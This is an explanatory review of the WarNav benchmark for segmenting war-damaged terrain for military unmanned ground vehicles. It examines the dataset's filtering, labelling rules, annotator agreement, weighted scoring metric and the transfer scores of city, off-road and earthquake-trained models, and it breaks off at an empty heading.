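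The archive's rules affect which terrain it shows. According to Dattalion's *End users instructions*, volunteers collect pictures of destroyed buildings and infrastructure, damaged cars, mines and unexploded ordnance, among other things. They reject pictures that show Ukrainian military positions or strategic objects, and anything from Russian sources. These rules are sensible for an archive that anyone can download, including the Russian army, but they probably exclude much of the ground where UGVs work, such as trench lines and the supply tracks leading to them.

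### Filtering and splitting the images

The WarNav team first filed a declaration under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, committing to use encrypted drives and to delete the image data after selection. They downloaded the archive, set aside the videos and text files, and wrote a protocol with examples of images to keep and discard. Each team member then reviewed the images from certain months and removed night scenes, interiors, close-ups of objects and building façades with no road in view. They also removed images containing blood, bodies or blurred areas. A second, faster review caught the remaining outliers.

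The team did all of this by eye, using a method borrowed from photography competitions, where judges spend a few seconds on each picture in the early rounds. At five seconds each, 20,000 images would take one person about 28 hours. The team decided against a vision-language model, which can describe images in text, because they did not know how reliable it would be on destroyed scenes. That was probably wise, since a model that failed to recognise a road under rubble would have discarded some of the most useful images.

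The team then divided the images by month:

| Set | Images | Months | Labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 5,354 | 8 | No |
| Validation | 100 | 1 | Yes |
| Test | 100 | 2 | Yes |

The images are split by month, so no month appears in more than one set. People can take dozens of photographs of the same street after a missile strike, and a random split would put some of them in the training set and others in the test set. A model could then do well on the test partly because it had trained on photographs of that street, a problem that splitting by month largely prevents.

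The split also limits the test images to two months of weather, so a good score on them may not carry over to snow or spring mud. Different people filtered different months, so some of the difference between the sets may come from who picked the images, although the second review could have reduced this.

The team left the training images unlabelled to encourage methods that do not need labels, and did not train their own models on them. Labelling them would also have been slow. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016) reports that detailed labelling and quality control took more than an hour and a half per image. At that rate, labelling the training set would take about 8,000 hours, although WarNav's shorter list of classes should make the work faster.

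### Classes and labelling rules

Annotators drew polygons around regions of each image and gave every pixel one label. Five of the labels count towards the score:

| Class | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Road | Surfaces meant for civilian traffic, usually paved |
| Drivable | Other ground that a military 4x4 could cross, such as dirt tracks and open fields |
| Pedestrian | People |
| Vehicle | Civilian vehicles that look capable of moving |
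| Background | Everything else, including buildings, vegetation, sky, rubble, craters and wrecks |

A sixth label, overlay, marks captions and graphics that someone added after the photograph was taken, and scoring ignores those pixels.

Annotators label a car as a vehicle if it could drive off, and as background if it couldn't. An intact parked car is a vehicle, because a planner should allow for it moving, while a burnt-out shell or half a car is background. Craters are "generally" background, which leaves annotators some discretion over shallow ones. Where dense vegetation completely hides the ground, annotators mark background because they can't tell what is underneath. They ignore branches, leaves and overhead cables that cross the image without obstructing the unmanned vehicle.

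Annotators also do not mark small debris that a military vehicle could realistically drive over, so it takes the label of the ground around it. This is reasonable for a 4x4, but a small robot could get stuck on an unmarked lump of concrete even if its model matched every label in WarNav. Developers of small robots would need to relabel the images for their own vehicle before relying on the score.

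The annotation rules do not cover mines, although Dattalion collects pictures of them. An annotator could easily label a mine on the asphalt as road, and a model that did the same would lose no points.

### How far the annotators agreed

To check the labels, two more people independently labelled 10 of the test images. All three annotators chose the same label for 92.3% of pixels, and they chose three different labels for only 0.17%. The team used the labels from the annotator who was closest to the other two as the reference for these 10 images.

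Other datasets usually report agreement between two sets of labels, which is easier to achieve than agreement among three. When two of WarNav's annotators agree and the third does not, one of the three pairs still matches, so the average agreement between pairs is about 94.8%. In the Cityscapes study, two annotators matched on 96% of pixels in 30 images, or 98% excluding pixels that either had marked as unclear. *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (2016) reports only 82.4% when an annotator relabelled the same images later. That figure is lower partly because the annotator could choose names much more freely. In one image, for example, the annotator called the same region "snow" the first time and "ground" the second.

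WarNav's annotators agreed slightly less often than the Cityscapes annotators did, even though having only six labels to choose from should have made agreement easier. This suggests that damaged ground is harder to label than a city street, though 10 images are too few to be sure.

The overall figure also doesn't show where the annotators disagreed. *BhopalMLS* (2026) points out about its own lidar data that the largest classes dominate a total like this. WarNav's largest class by far is background, much of which is sky and buildings that annotators would agree on. If background covers 70% of the pixels and the annotators disagreed only about the other 30%, they disagreed about a quarter of that 30%.

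The WarNav team also calculated agreement by class using the Dice coefficient, a close relative of IoU:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Every pair of annotators scored above 0.95 for background, vehicle, pedestrian and overlay, but lower for road and drivable. The team considers this unimportant for military use because both classes are navigable. That reasoning holds if the annotators disagreed about whether firm ground was road or field, but not if they disagreed about whether the vehicle could drive there at all.

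The high Dice score for background does not answer the question. If two annotators each mark 70% of an image as background, they can have a Dice score of 0.95 and still disagree about background on 7% of all pixels, which is close to the total disagreement. Merging road and drivable into one class and recalculating the agreement would answer it.

Using the other annotators' labels for these 10 images changed the models' test scores by less than 0.3 percentage points, which the team takes as confirmation that the labels are consistent. But the other 90 test images kept their original labels, so the scores could change several times as much if a second annotator relabelled all 100.

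### The weighted score

Plain mIoU counts every pixel equally. The WarNav team wanted errors near the vehicle to count for more than errors far away, and errors inside a region to count for more than errors along its edge. Their weighted version, wmIoU, gives each pixel $p$ a weight $W(p)$. If $P$ is the set of pixels that the model assigns to a class and $G$ is the set that the annotator assigned to it, then

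$$\text{wIoU} = \frac{\sum_{p \in P \cap G} W(p)}{\sum_{p \in P \cup G} W(p)}, \qquad W(p) = e^{0.3\,D(p)}, \qquad D(p) = D_1(p)\,D_2(p)$$

and wmIoU is the mean of wIoU over the five classes.

$D_1$ depends on the pixel's height in the image, a rough proxy for distance from the camera. The team finds the highest pixel that is not background and treats its row as the upper limit of the navigable area. $D_1$ falls from 1 at the bottom of the image to 0.8 at that row, then drops to 0.2 just above it and reaches 0.1 at the top. $D_2$ is the pixel's distance from the nearest pixel of another class, divided by the largest such distance in the same connected region. It is close to 0 at the edge of a region and 1 at the pixel farthest from the edge.

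Since $D$ lies between 0 and 1, the weights lie between 1 and $e^{0.3}$, or about 1.35, so the most important pixel in an image counts for at most 35% more than the least important one. For example, the central pixel of a crater in the middle of a road, at a height where $D_1$ is 0.9, has a weight of $e^{0.27}$, or 1.31. A pixel in the middle of the sky, with $D_1$ at 0.15, has a weight of 1.05, so the crater pixel counts for only a quarter more.

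The crater can lose even this small advantage. In a badly damaged street, it may touch rubble, which touches a building, which touches the sky. All of these are background, so the formula as printed treats them as one region. If the crater's centre is 50 pixels from the road and the deepest point of the sky is 400 pixels from any other class, the crater's $D_2$ is 0.125 and its weight is 1.03, slightly less than the sky's.

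The formula adapts one from *Weighted Intersection over Union (wIoU)* (Cho, 2021), which had the opposite purpose of emphasising edges. Cho's weights are $e^{-\alpha D}$, where $D$ depends only on the distance from the edge. With $\alpha$ at 0.01 or 0.1, Cho's score behaved almost like ordinary IoU, and at 1 it began to give different scores to images that IoU scored the same. WarNav uses 0.3, which is nearer the end of that range where the weighting has little effect. $\alpha$ would have to be about 2.3 for the most important pixel to count ten times as much as the least important.

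A simpler way to emphasise nearby ground is to score it separately. *Risk-Aware Occupancy for Safety-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) does this for squares 15 and 30 m across around the vehicle. WarNav's photographs have no measured distances, but a separate score for the lower part of each image would be a fair approximation.

Averaging over classes has a much larger effect on the score than the weights. Pedestrians take up few pixels in WarNav but account for a fifth of the score. If a model's wIoU for pedestrians falls from 0.8 to 0.4, its wmIoU falls by 8 points, even if the errors cover fewer pixels than a single crater.

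### How a good score can hide a crater

Suppose an image has a million pixels, of which 300,000 are drivable and the rest are background. A model labels everything correctly except for a 10,000-pixel crater, which it calls drivable. Its IoU for drivable ground is

$$\frac{300{,}000}{300{,}000 + 10{,}000} = 96.8\%$$

and its IoU for background is 98.6%. Giving every crater pixel the maximum weight of 1.35, and every other pixel a weight of 1, lowers the drivable score only to 95.7%. By either measure this is an excellent result, and the vehicle is in the crater.

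A large crater, perhaps 200 pixels wide and 50 high, also covers ten thousand pixels. If each pixel covers 0.001 radians and the camera is 1.5 m up, a crater 2 m across and 20 m away takes up at most about 700 pixels. Mislabelling it leaves the IoU at 99.8%, so the score barely drops when the model misses a crater that the vehicle still has plenty of room to avoid.

*Safety Metrics for Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2021) gives an example from real segmentation results. A model labelled about 86% of the pixels correctly in one image and 84% in another, but only the first contained an error the researchers judged unsafe.

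One remedy is to count obstacles instead of pixels. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) tested detectors on 327 photographs containing 388 road obstacles, such as stuffed toys and tree stumps, which covered 0.1% of the image on average. When set to find 95% of obstacle pixels, the best detector had a false-alarm rate of only 0.8%. But it missed 136 of the 388 obstacles when a detection had to overlap an obstacle by just over 25% to count. Newer detectors may well do better, but the gap between pixel scores and obstacle counts would remain a problem for any benchmark that reports only pixel scores.

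WarNav's labels allow this kind of count for some craters. A patch of background completely surrounded by road or drivable ground is almost certainly an obstacle, so software could find these patches and check whether the model detected each one. Craters that touch the roadside merge with the rest of the background, so someone would have to outline them again, which is manageable for 200 images.

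Separating false-drivable errors from false-blocked ones would be easier still. *SAM-VTP* (2026), which predicts how traversable each pixel is on a scale from 0 to 1, reports bias, the average of prediction minus truth. If drivable ground counts as 1 and background as 0, the model that missed the crater has a bias of +1%, while one that wrongly blocked 10,000 pixels of firm ground has a bias of −1%. A model that makes both errors equally often has a bias of zero, so developers should also report the two error rates separately.

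*IDD-AW* (2023), a benchmark for bad weather and disorderly traffic, instead penalises errors more heavily when they involve safety-critical classes, such as pedestrians, vehicles and traffic signs. Using that score for craters would require a separate crater class, which WarNav does not have.

### What the photographs represent

The images show real war damage, including burning crop fields and blast craters in roads, which the WarNav team says would be very hard to recreate at a test site. But people took the pictures, mostly for purposes other than driving. Dattalion's *Disclaimer* (2022) says that most of the footage comes from witnesses, usually with smartphones, and that some of it is poor quality. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, adds that social media platforms compress posted images, so some fine detail may be lost before Dattalion collects them.

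A standing person holds a phone about 1.5 m above the ground, while the camera on a small UGV may be only 0.5 m up. Because a lower camera captures less of a crater, WarNav may make craters look easier to detect than they are for a small robot. Photographers also tend to point the camera at the damage and stand where they can see it well, whereas a vehicle's camera records whatever is ahead, with motion blur and mud on the lens.

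WarNav's images are separate photographs, so they cannot be used to test whether a model's labels stay consistent from one frame to the next. This consistency matters for a moving vehicle because a crater that the model detects in one frame and misses in the next may disappear from the vehicle's map. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) measures frame-to-frame consistency directly.

Removing images with bodies or blood is easy to defend ethically, but it probably leaves the test with few images of people lying on the ground. A WarNav pedestrian score is therefore poor evidence that a model would recognise a wounded soldier.

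The WarNav team also had a technical reason for removing blurred images. Dattalion's sources had often blurred bodies or faces, and the team worried that a model trained on such images would learn to associate blur with people. They kept images of unblurred people who could not be identified.

### Privacy and tampered images

Coupvent des Graviers and colleagues acknowledge that some of the photographs may contain identifiable people, including vulnerable ones. A UGV needs to process similar images to avoid running anyone over, but storing such images and training on them brings additional duties under the GDPR. Dattalion has no consent from anyone in its images, and anyone shown can ask for their image to stop being used.

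Licensing prevents the WarNav team from sharing the photographs, so they publish the file names and label masks, and other researchers have to download the images from Dattalion. If Dattalion removes any of the images, later scores will not be fully comparable with earlier ones. Dattalion's terms also forbid commercial use, although they refer to exceptions in Ukrainian law for scientific and educational purposes. A published benchmark seems likely to qualify as science, but a company that used the images to develop a vehicle for sale would have a weaker case for an exception.

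Other organisations that handle such material also limit what they publish. The investigative group Bellingcat leaves posts out of its incident map, *Civilian Harm in Ukraine*, if they might reveal who was filming, partly because people have tried to harm or discredit those who post. It also leaves out close images of bodies that viewers might identify. Any dataset that draws on carefully screened archives is therefore likely to lack images of people lying on the ground, even if its own rules allow them.

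The WarNav team also worries that someone could alter the images on a remote server before researchers download them. The labelled images are fairly well protected, because annotators studied each one while drawing the polygons, and a single fake would be only 1% of the test set. The unlabelled training images are more exposed, because the team probably spent only seconds on each, and a model adapted on them would learn from any altered images.

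An image can also be false or misdated before it reaches the archive. Dattalion sorts its material into Official, Trusted and Not Verified folders, and it has no reliable source on record for most of what it collected up to 11 April 2022. The filtering steps in the WarNav paper don't use these categories. The Reuters Institute's *How Bellingcat collects, verifies and archives digital evidence of war crimes* describes a stricter protocol, in which war crimes investigators verify social media evidence before archiving it. The protocol was first tested on air strikes in Yemen and later updated for Ukraine.

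A wrong location does little harm for segmentation, because a crater looks much the same in any town. A wrong date can do more harm if an old photograph circulates again and Dattalion files it under a later month. Copies could then end up in both the training and test sets, giving a model trained on them an unfair advantage. Searching for near-identical images across the months would catch most such copies. Publishing a checksum for each file, a short code that changes if the file does, would also let later users detect tampering that occurred after the team downloaded the images.

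## How models trained on city, off-road and earthquake images scored in war scenes

Coupvent des Graviers and colleagues measured zero-shot transfer in three experiments on WarNav's labelled images. Models that scored over 90% on intact cities scored between 51% and 62% on the test images. Adding off-road and earthquake images to the training data brought the best score to 64.9%.

### Models trained on Cityscapes

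The first experiment compared three networks trained on Cityscapes. A car with cameras behind its windscreen recorded that dataset in 50 cities, mostly German, in spring, summer and autumn. According to *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, the recording team avoided heavy rain and snow. They picked 5,000 frames by hand for detailed labelling, including 2,975 for training and 500 for validation.

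DeepLabv3+ (2018) is a convolutional network, which builds up its labels from small neighbourhoods of pixels. SegFormer (2021) and Mask2Former (2022) use transformers, which can also relate distant parts of an image to each other. WarNav used public versions of all three that others had already trained.

These networks output Cityscapes' 19 classes, so the team converted each class to one of WarNav's five. Road stayed road, and sidewalk and terrain became drivable. People and riders became pedestrian, and everything from bicycles to trains became vehicle. The other classes, such as buildings, vegetation, walls and sky, became background.

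| Network | Parameters (millions) | Cityscapes, 19 classes (mIoU) | Cityscapes, 5 classes (mIoU) | WarNav test (wmIoU) | WarNav validation (wmIoU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+ | 66 | 76.2% | 91.2% | 53.3% | 46.7% |
| Mask2Former | 104 | 83.3% | 93.5% | 51.4% | 49.8% |
| SegFormer-B5 | 85 | 82.4% | 92.7% | 61.5% | 58.1% |

Parameters are the numbers a network adjusts during training. The five-class scores on Cityscapes are higher than the 19-class scores because confusing a pole with a traffic sign no longer counts as an error.

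Suppose a single class's errors are half false positives and half misses. At an IoU of 92.7%, about 4% of the pixels the model assigns to that class are wrong, compared with about 24% at an IoU of 61.5%.

Mask2Former had the best score on Cityscapes and the worst on the WarNav test images, so a developer who chose a network by its Cityscapes score would have picked the worst of the three for the WarNav images. The WarNav paper suggests that Mask2Former overfits because it also learns to separate individual objects, such as one parked car from the next. That may be right, but the experiment can't confirm it because the three networks also differ in size, in the component that extracts image features (the backbone), and probably in how their developers trained them. A fairer test would train Mask2Former and SegFormer with the same backbone and procedure.

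### How much of the drop comes from the metric

The 92.7% on Cityscapes is plain mIoU and the 61.5% on WarNav is a weighted mIoU (wmIoU), so the two scores are not directly comparable. Coupvent des Graviers and colleagues do not report plain mIoU on WarNav, but the weights limit how far it can be from 61.5%.

Each pixel's weight is between 1 and 1.35, so weighting can change the ratio of correct to incorrect pixels in a class by a factor of at most 1.35. A score of 61.5% is a ratio of 61.5 to 38.5, or 1.60. Dividing by 1.35 gives 1.18, or a score of 54.2%, and multiplying by 1.35 gives 2.16, or 68.3%. Averaging over five classes cannot widen this range. SegFormer-B5's plain mIoU on WarNav is therefore at most 68.3%, 24 points below its score on Cityscapes.

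The benchmarks also differ in which pixels they score. Cityscapes ignores unclear regions and some rare classes, whereas WarNav includes regions that are hard to label, such as rubble. This makes WarNav harder but suits its purpose, because a vehicle can't ignore those regions.

### Larger and smaller models

SegFormer comes in six sizes, from B0 to B5. The second experiment compared all six, again trained on Cityscapes.

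| SegFormer version | Parameters (millions) | Cityscapes, 5 classes (mIoU) | WarNav test (wmIoU) | WarNav validation (wmIoU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 3.7 | 90.8% | 56.0% | 52.3% |
| B1 | 13.7 | 91.8% | 54.9% | 49.8% |
| B2 | 27.5 | 92.4% | 55.6% | 53.2% |
| B3 | 47.3 | 92.7% | 58.9% | 55.2% |
| B4 | 64.1 | 92.7% | 60.6% | 56.4% |
| B5 | 84.7 | 92.7% | 61.5% | 58.1% |

Scores improved with model size from B2 upwards, but B1 scored lower than B0 on both sets, an exception to the gradual improvement that Coupvent des Graviers and colleagues describe. B5 has 23 times as many parameters as B0 and scored 5.5 points higher on the test set, compared with 1.9 points higher on Cityscapes. Size therefore seems to help more in war scenes than in intact cities, although even B5 scored far lower in war scenes than on Cityscapes.

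The smallest SegFormer also beat both DeepLabv3+ and Mask2Former on both WarNav sets, even though Mask2Former has 28 times as many parameters. This result favours small robots, which can't carry a powerful computer. *Characterization of Semantic Segmentation Models on Mobile Platforms for Self-Navigation* (Zelek and Jeon, 2022) timed six older networks on two compact Nvidia computers. The three fastest processed frames two to three times as quickly as the rest. At 5 m/s, every extra 0.2 seconds of processing adds a metre to the stopping distance, so a smaller model with a slightly lower score could be the safer choice. The WarNav paper gives no processing speeds, so developers have to measure that trade-off themselves.

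### Off-road and earthquake images

For the third experiment, the WarNav team trained SegFormer-B5 themselves on different datasets: Cityscapes, the off-road dataset RUGD, and a set of earthquake photographs.

Wigness, Eum and colleagues (2019) recorded video from a small unmanned robot in unstructured terrain for *A RUGD Dataset for Autonomous Navigation and Visual Perception*, with disaster relief and off-road navigation in mind. According to Dataset Ninja, an online catalogue that reproduces much of their description, a person steered the robot at up to 1 m/s around creeks, parks, woodland trails and a village. About 65% of the images come from the trails and under 2% from the village. Trees appear in nearly all the images and fill 39% of the picture on average. People are not among the ten most common classes.

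RUGD's camera was close to the ground, well below a car's windscreen or a photographer's hands, which is useful for anyone building a small UGV. The catalogue gives its height as less than 25 cm but also places it just above the top of a robot 39 cm high, so about 40 cm is more likely.

The WarNav team used 4,375 RUGD images for training, more than the 2,975 from Cityscapes, but many of the RUGD images are near-duplicates. RUGD's annotators labelled every fifth frame of video that mostly ran at 15 frames per second, so at 1 m/s the robot moved only 33 cm between labelled images. The dataset comes from 18 videos of about three minutes each. In Cityscapes, only one frame in each 30-frame clip has a detailed label map.

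The earthquake photographs come from Zelek and Jeon, who built a small self-driving vehicle for disaster zones. They collected 737 images showing road cracks, debris, puddles, people and vehicles, many taken from the low angle of such a vehicle. They used 687 for training and 50 for validation (the WarNav paper reports 686 and 50).

The two papers describe the earthquake labels differently. Zelek and Jeon say the cracks relevant to their vehicle are generally tens of centimetres wide or more, while Coupvent des Graviers and colleagues say the labels highlight every small crack. If the second description is right, a model trained on these images will make false-blocked errors by WarNav's standard, which treats minor debris as part of the road.

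### Fitting three sets of labels together

To train one model on several datasets, the WarNav team needed a shared list of classes. They kept road, drivable and person, and split vehicles into cars, two-wheelers and other vehicles. They divided background into sky, vegetation, buildings, road obstacles, side obstacles and water, because they believed combining very different things in one class could harm training. They merged these 12 classes back into five to score the results on WarNav.

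Some of the conversions could mislead a model about war damage. RUGD's "rock bed" class, which covers stony ground such as a creek bed, was relabelled as drivable. A street covered in broken masonry can look similar, so the model might label rubble as drivable (a false-drivable error). How often this happens depends partly on whether the training images include the creek video, the only one with much rock bed. RUGD's bridges were relabelled as buildings, which count as background, so a vehicle using the model might also fail to cross a bridge.

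Road obstacles are another weak point. Cityscapes has no matching class, RUGD has logs and rocks, and the earthquake set has cracks. None of the three has a class for shell craters. A model is still scored as correct if it labels a crater as any class that is merged into background, but the closest match in any of the three sets is a crack in a road.

The team also had to correct the earthquake labels, because annotators had marked grass sometimes as vegetation and sometimes as "other", and had put all vehicles in one class. The team used a SegFormer-B5 trained on Cityscapes to relabel the grass and separate the vehicles by type, so the "earthquake" model was trained partly on a Cityscapes model's predictions. If the team relabelled the 50 earthquake test images in the same way, Cityscapes-trained models also had a slight advantage on them.

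Other researchers convert the same labels differently. *A Cross-Scale Decoder with Token Refinement for Off-Road Semantic Segmentation* (2026) groups RUGD's trees, poles and vehicles together, whereas the WarNav team puts them in three classes. It also warns that RUGD's labels often have thick or ambiguous transitions between types of terrain. *GANav* (2021), which describes a segmentation network for off-road robots, notes that a tree can be an obstacle or part of the background, and that a dataset might not label the two separately. When both kinds of tree share a label, a conversion table cannot separate them.

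*Survey on Datasets for Perception in Unstructured Outdoor Environments* (2024) calls for more attention to compatible annotation policies across datasets. Another option is to train models on ranked levels of driveability, from easy to impassable. In *Navigation-Oriented Scene Understanding for Robotic Autonomy*, labels that reflected this ranking made predictions more cautious, especially where the border between levels was ambiguous.

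### Scores by training set

In the results table, the Cityscapes, RUGD and earthquake columns show plain mIoU over the 12 shared classes, and the WarNav columns show the weighted score over five classes.

| Training images | Cityscapes | RUGD | Earthquake | WarNav test | WarNav validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes (2,975) | 89.1% | 41.1% | 52.1% | 58.8% | 59.9% |
| RUGD (4,375) | 51.3% | 71.5% | 41.9% | 45.6% | 44.6% |
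| Earthquake (686) | 61.2% | 39.2% | 73.9% | 56.0% | 57.9% |
| All three (8,036) | 87.4% | 68.7% | 75.9% | 64.9% | 63.9% |

Each single-dataset model did best on images from its own dataset. On Cityscapes, the RUGD model scored 37.8 points lower than the Cityscapes model. The largest such gaps on RUGD and the earthquake images were 32.3 and 32.0 points. Large domain gaps evidently occur even without war damage, as between the woodland trails in RUGD and the German streets in Cityscapes.

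These gaps come partly from differences in the class lists. RUGD has no class that corresponds to "other vehicle", so a model trained on it cannot label a bus correctly. If the scores are averages over the shared classes each dataset contains, that missing class alone would limit the RUGD model to 90% on Cityscapes, which has ten of them. A Cityscapes model cannot output road obstacles or water, which would limit it to 82% on RUGD's 11 classes. The WarNav scores are less affected because every model can output at least one class that merges into each of the five classes used there.

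The WarNav paper also shows predictions for a few test images. In intact urban scenes, the Cityscapes model segmented vehicles and pedestrians well. In rural or damaged scenes, it distinguished drivable ground poorly and failed to identify craters and other obstacles on the road. The RUGD model was better at finding roads and drivable ground in less structured scenes but worse with people, vehicles and small obstacles. The earthquake model detected obstacles amid destruction best, including small ones, but recognised people and vehicles poorly, which are rare in its training images.

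These examples are the paper's only direct evidence that city-trained models miss craters. The conclusion is believable given what Cityscapes contains, but the team picked the images and did not count how many craters each model missed across the test set.

The RUGD model scored 13 points lower than the Cityscapes model, even though it looked better in the examples at finding drivable ground outside intact streets. This could be because the score is an average over classes, and people and vehicles make up two fifths of it. The paper gives no per-class scores, so the ones below are invented, but they produce exactly the published averages.

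| Class | Cityscapes model (invented) | RUGD model (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Road | 50% | 60% |
| Drivable | 40% | 60% |
| Background | 84% | 85% |
| Vehicle | 60% | 15% |
| Pedestrian | 60% | 8% |
| **Mean** | **58.8%** | **45.6%** |

With these numbers, the RUGD model would be the better guide to where the vehicle can drive, but a very poor one for avoiding people. The real scores may be very different, but the published averages don't rule out this pattern. Real scores can vary widely between classes. In *GANav*, a network called PSPNet labelled 93% of pixels correctly in off-road images and had a mean IoU of 67%, but its IoU for the "forbidden region" class was only 29%.

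### Which errors cost the most points

Under WarNav's rules, a model makes an error if it labels a burnt-out car as "car" or a crater as "road". The first error is mostly harmless and the second is dangerous, but the first can lower the score more. In a hypothetical test set, 70% of pixels are background, 15% drivable, 12% road, 2% vehicle and 1% pedestrian. A model makes only one kind of error, on 1% of all pixels. The table shows how far its plain mIoU falls below 100%.

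| Error | Points lost | Effect on a 4x4 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrecks labelled as vehicles | 7.0 | Drives around them |
| Dirt track labelled as road | 2.9 | None |
| Craters labelled as road | 1.8 | May drive into them |

Errors on the wrecks lower the score most because the vehicle class is small. Wrongly adding 1% of the image to a class that should cover 2% reduces its IoU to 67%, while adding the same area to road reduces road's IoU only to 92%. Confusing a dirt track with a road lowers the score more than missing the craters does because it affects two fairly small classes.

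This makes it hard to say how dangerous a score of 61.5% is. The missing 38.5 points could come mostly from wrecks labelled as cars and tracks labelled as roads, or they could include every crater in the test set. The combined model's gain might also come largely from labelling wrecks as background, which would do little for safety.

Zelek and Jeon had the same problem with their vehicle. Some of their networks labelled debris as cracks, but the vehicle still avoided it because both were impassable. They therefore also scored the networks on just two categories, traversable and obstacle. Mean IoU was much higher than with the full list of classes, and their discussion implies that it rose from about 60% to about 80%.

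Four of the seven networks also made a dangerous error, labelling a noticeable part of one crack as safe road. Zelek and Jeon report that the vehicle did not fall in, because most of the crack's pixels were still labelled correctly. That is reassuring for cracks of that size, but a small hole covers fewer pixels, so there are fewer correct labels to offset the wrong ones.

Someone could rescore the WarNav models in the same way without new labels, by merging road with drivable, and background with vehicles and pedestrians. A table of how many pixels of each true class received each predicted class would be even more useful, because it would show directly how much background the model labelled as road or drivable. An author could produce it in an afternoon from the existing predictions.

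### Whether variety or quantity helped

Coupvent des Graviers and colleagues attribute the combined model's success to the variety of its training images. They say it learned about people and vehicles from Cityscapes, how to tell roads from other drivable ground from RUGD, and about holes and debris from the earthquake images. But the combined model had 2.7 times as many training images as the Cityscapes model, so the number of images could have contributed too.

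The single-dataset results suggest that the number of training images is not the main explanation. RUGD was the largest of the three datasets, with 4,375 images, and produced the lowest WarNav scores. The earthquake set had 686 images, less than a quarter as many as Cityscapes, but its model came within three points of the Cityscapes model on both WarNav sets. Each earthquake image apparently helped far more than each RUGD image, although the relabelling gave the earthquake model some help from Cityscapes.

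The credit given to each dataset is more doubtful, because the team tested each one alone and all three together, but no pairs. If Cityscapes and the earthquake images together had also scored 65%, RUGD would have added nothing, even though it supplied 54% of the combined training images. Training on each of the three pairs would show what each dataset added. To separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, the team could also have trained on a mixture of 2,975 images, the size of the Cityscapes training set, and compared the result with that of Cityscapes alone.

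The size of the gain depends on which Cityscapes model is the baseline. On the test set, the combined model scored 6.1 points higher than the Cityscapes model in the same experiment, but only 3.4 points higher than SegFormer-B5 in the first experiment, which reached 61.5% with the same Cityscapes images. On the validation set, the gains were 4.0 and 5.8 points, respectively.

Mixing the datasets did little harm to scores outside the war scenes. Compared with the specialist models, the combined model lost 1.7 points on Cityscapes and 2.8 on RUGD, and gained 2.0 on the earthquake images. A developer who has to send a vehicle out before any local images exist should probably train on all three datasets, since nothing in these results favours using Cityscapes alone.

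### How far 100 images can separate the models

WarNav reports no confidence intervals or repeated training runs, but two of its models happen to show how much scores can vary. The SegFormer-B5 in the first experiment and the Cityscapes model in the third have the same architecture and training set, but come from different training runs and use different numbers of classes (19 or 12). The model in the third experiment scored 2.7 points lower on the test set and 1.8 points higher on the validation set. If both models' scores were computed in the same way, differences of two or three points mean very little.

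Scores also depend on which images are used for evaluation. All eight models trained on the original 19 classes scored higher on the test set than on the validation set, by between 1.6 and 6.6 points. Coupvent des Graviers and colleagues describe the results as consistent across the two sets. This is true of the broad pattern, but DeepLabv3+ scored higher than Mask2Former on one set and lower on the other.

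Weather and light could explain some of this, because the test images were taken in two months and the validation images in a different one. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* reports that a network scored 4.5 points higher on images taken in cold weather than it did overall, which the researchers attributed to softer light under cloud.

If scores vary between images with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of 100 independent images has a standard error of $20/\sqrt{100} = 2$ points and a 95% interval of about ±4 points. Photographs of the same street are not independent. If the 100 images were really 25 groups of four near-identical views, the interval would be about ±8 points. These figures are only a rough guide to the uncertainty in WarNav's score, which pools pixels instead of averaging images. The difference between two models is more certain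 than either score alone, because a difficult image tends to lower both.

By this standard, the drop from Cityscapes to WarNav is far too large to be due to chance. RUGD's last place is also fairly secure, since it trailed by more than ten points on both sets. The combined model is probably better than the others, since it came first on both sets, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. The results are not enough to establish whether Cityscapes or the earthquake images transfer better, or whether B0 is better than B1.

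Researchers could check how reliable these scores are without labelling anything new. They could repeatedly draw random samples of streets from the test set, recalculate the scores each time and see how much they vary. Training each model several times would also show how much its scores depend on chance.

All these scores come from networks published between 2018 and 2022. Searches turned up no later results on WarNav, so it is unclear how much of the gap newer models would close.

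## Transfer between off-road datasets and zero-shot use of foundation models

The model trained only on RUGD, the off-road dataset, had the lowest WarNav score of the three single-dataset models. War damage may explain the low score, or a model trained on a few woodland trails might do badly in any other off-road place. Researchers can test the second explanation by training a model on one peacetime off-road dataset and scoring it on another.

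*Multi-resolution and multi-domain analysis of off-road datasets for autonomous driving* trained convolutional networks on two datasets from nominally similar off-road places and found limits to how well the networks transferred. In *Uncertainty-aware Perception Models for Off-road Autonomous Unmanned Ground Vehicles*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2022) argued that the datasets of the time lacked variety in season, location, classes and time of day. They trained one model on several datasets together and had it estimate its own uncertainty by running the network with different parts switched off and comparing the outputs. They report that this improved performance by a significant margin, and they tested the model on data from a UGV at a new site. Larger datasets released since then allow transfer to be studied in more detail.

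### RELLIS-3D, GOOSE and GOOSE-Ex

| Dataset | Place | Vehicle | Labelled images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RELLIS-3D | A university campus in Texas | Warthog, a wheeled robot | 6,235 | 20 |
| GOOSE | A fairly small part of Germany | MuCAR-3, an off-road car | 10,000 | 64 |
| GOOSE-Ex | Various sites in Germany | An excavator and a four-legged robot | 5,000 | 64 |

For *RELLIS-3D Dataset* (2020), Jiang, Osteen and colleagues recorded fields and trails on Texas A&M University's Rellis Campus and labelled 13,556 lidar scans. *The GOOSE Dataset for Perception in Unstructured Environments* (2023) criticises RELLIS-3D for covering a single environment, where the light and the look of each class hardly change.

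GOOSE covers more terrain, but its data comes from only one vehicle. *Excavating in the Wild* (Hagmanns, Mortimer and colleagues, 2024) therefore added GOOSE-Ex, with funding from the German armed forces' procurement office. GOOSE-Ex contains 2,800 frames recorded from a tracked excavator and 2,200 from Spot, Boston Dynamics' robot dog. The sites include a landfill, a quarry and a construction site with an excavator training area, which makes its terrain the closest of the three datasets to broken ground.

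### Scores from one dataset to another

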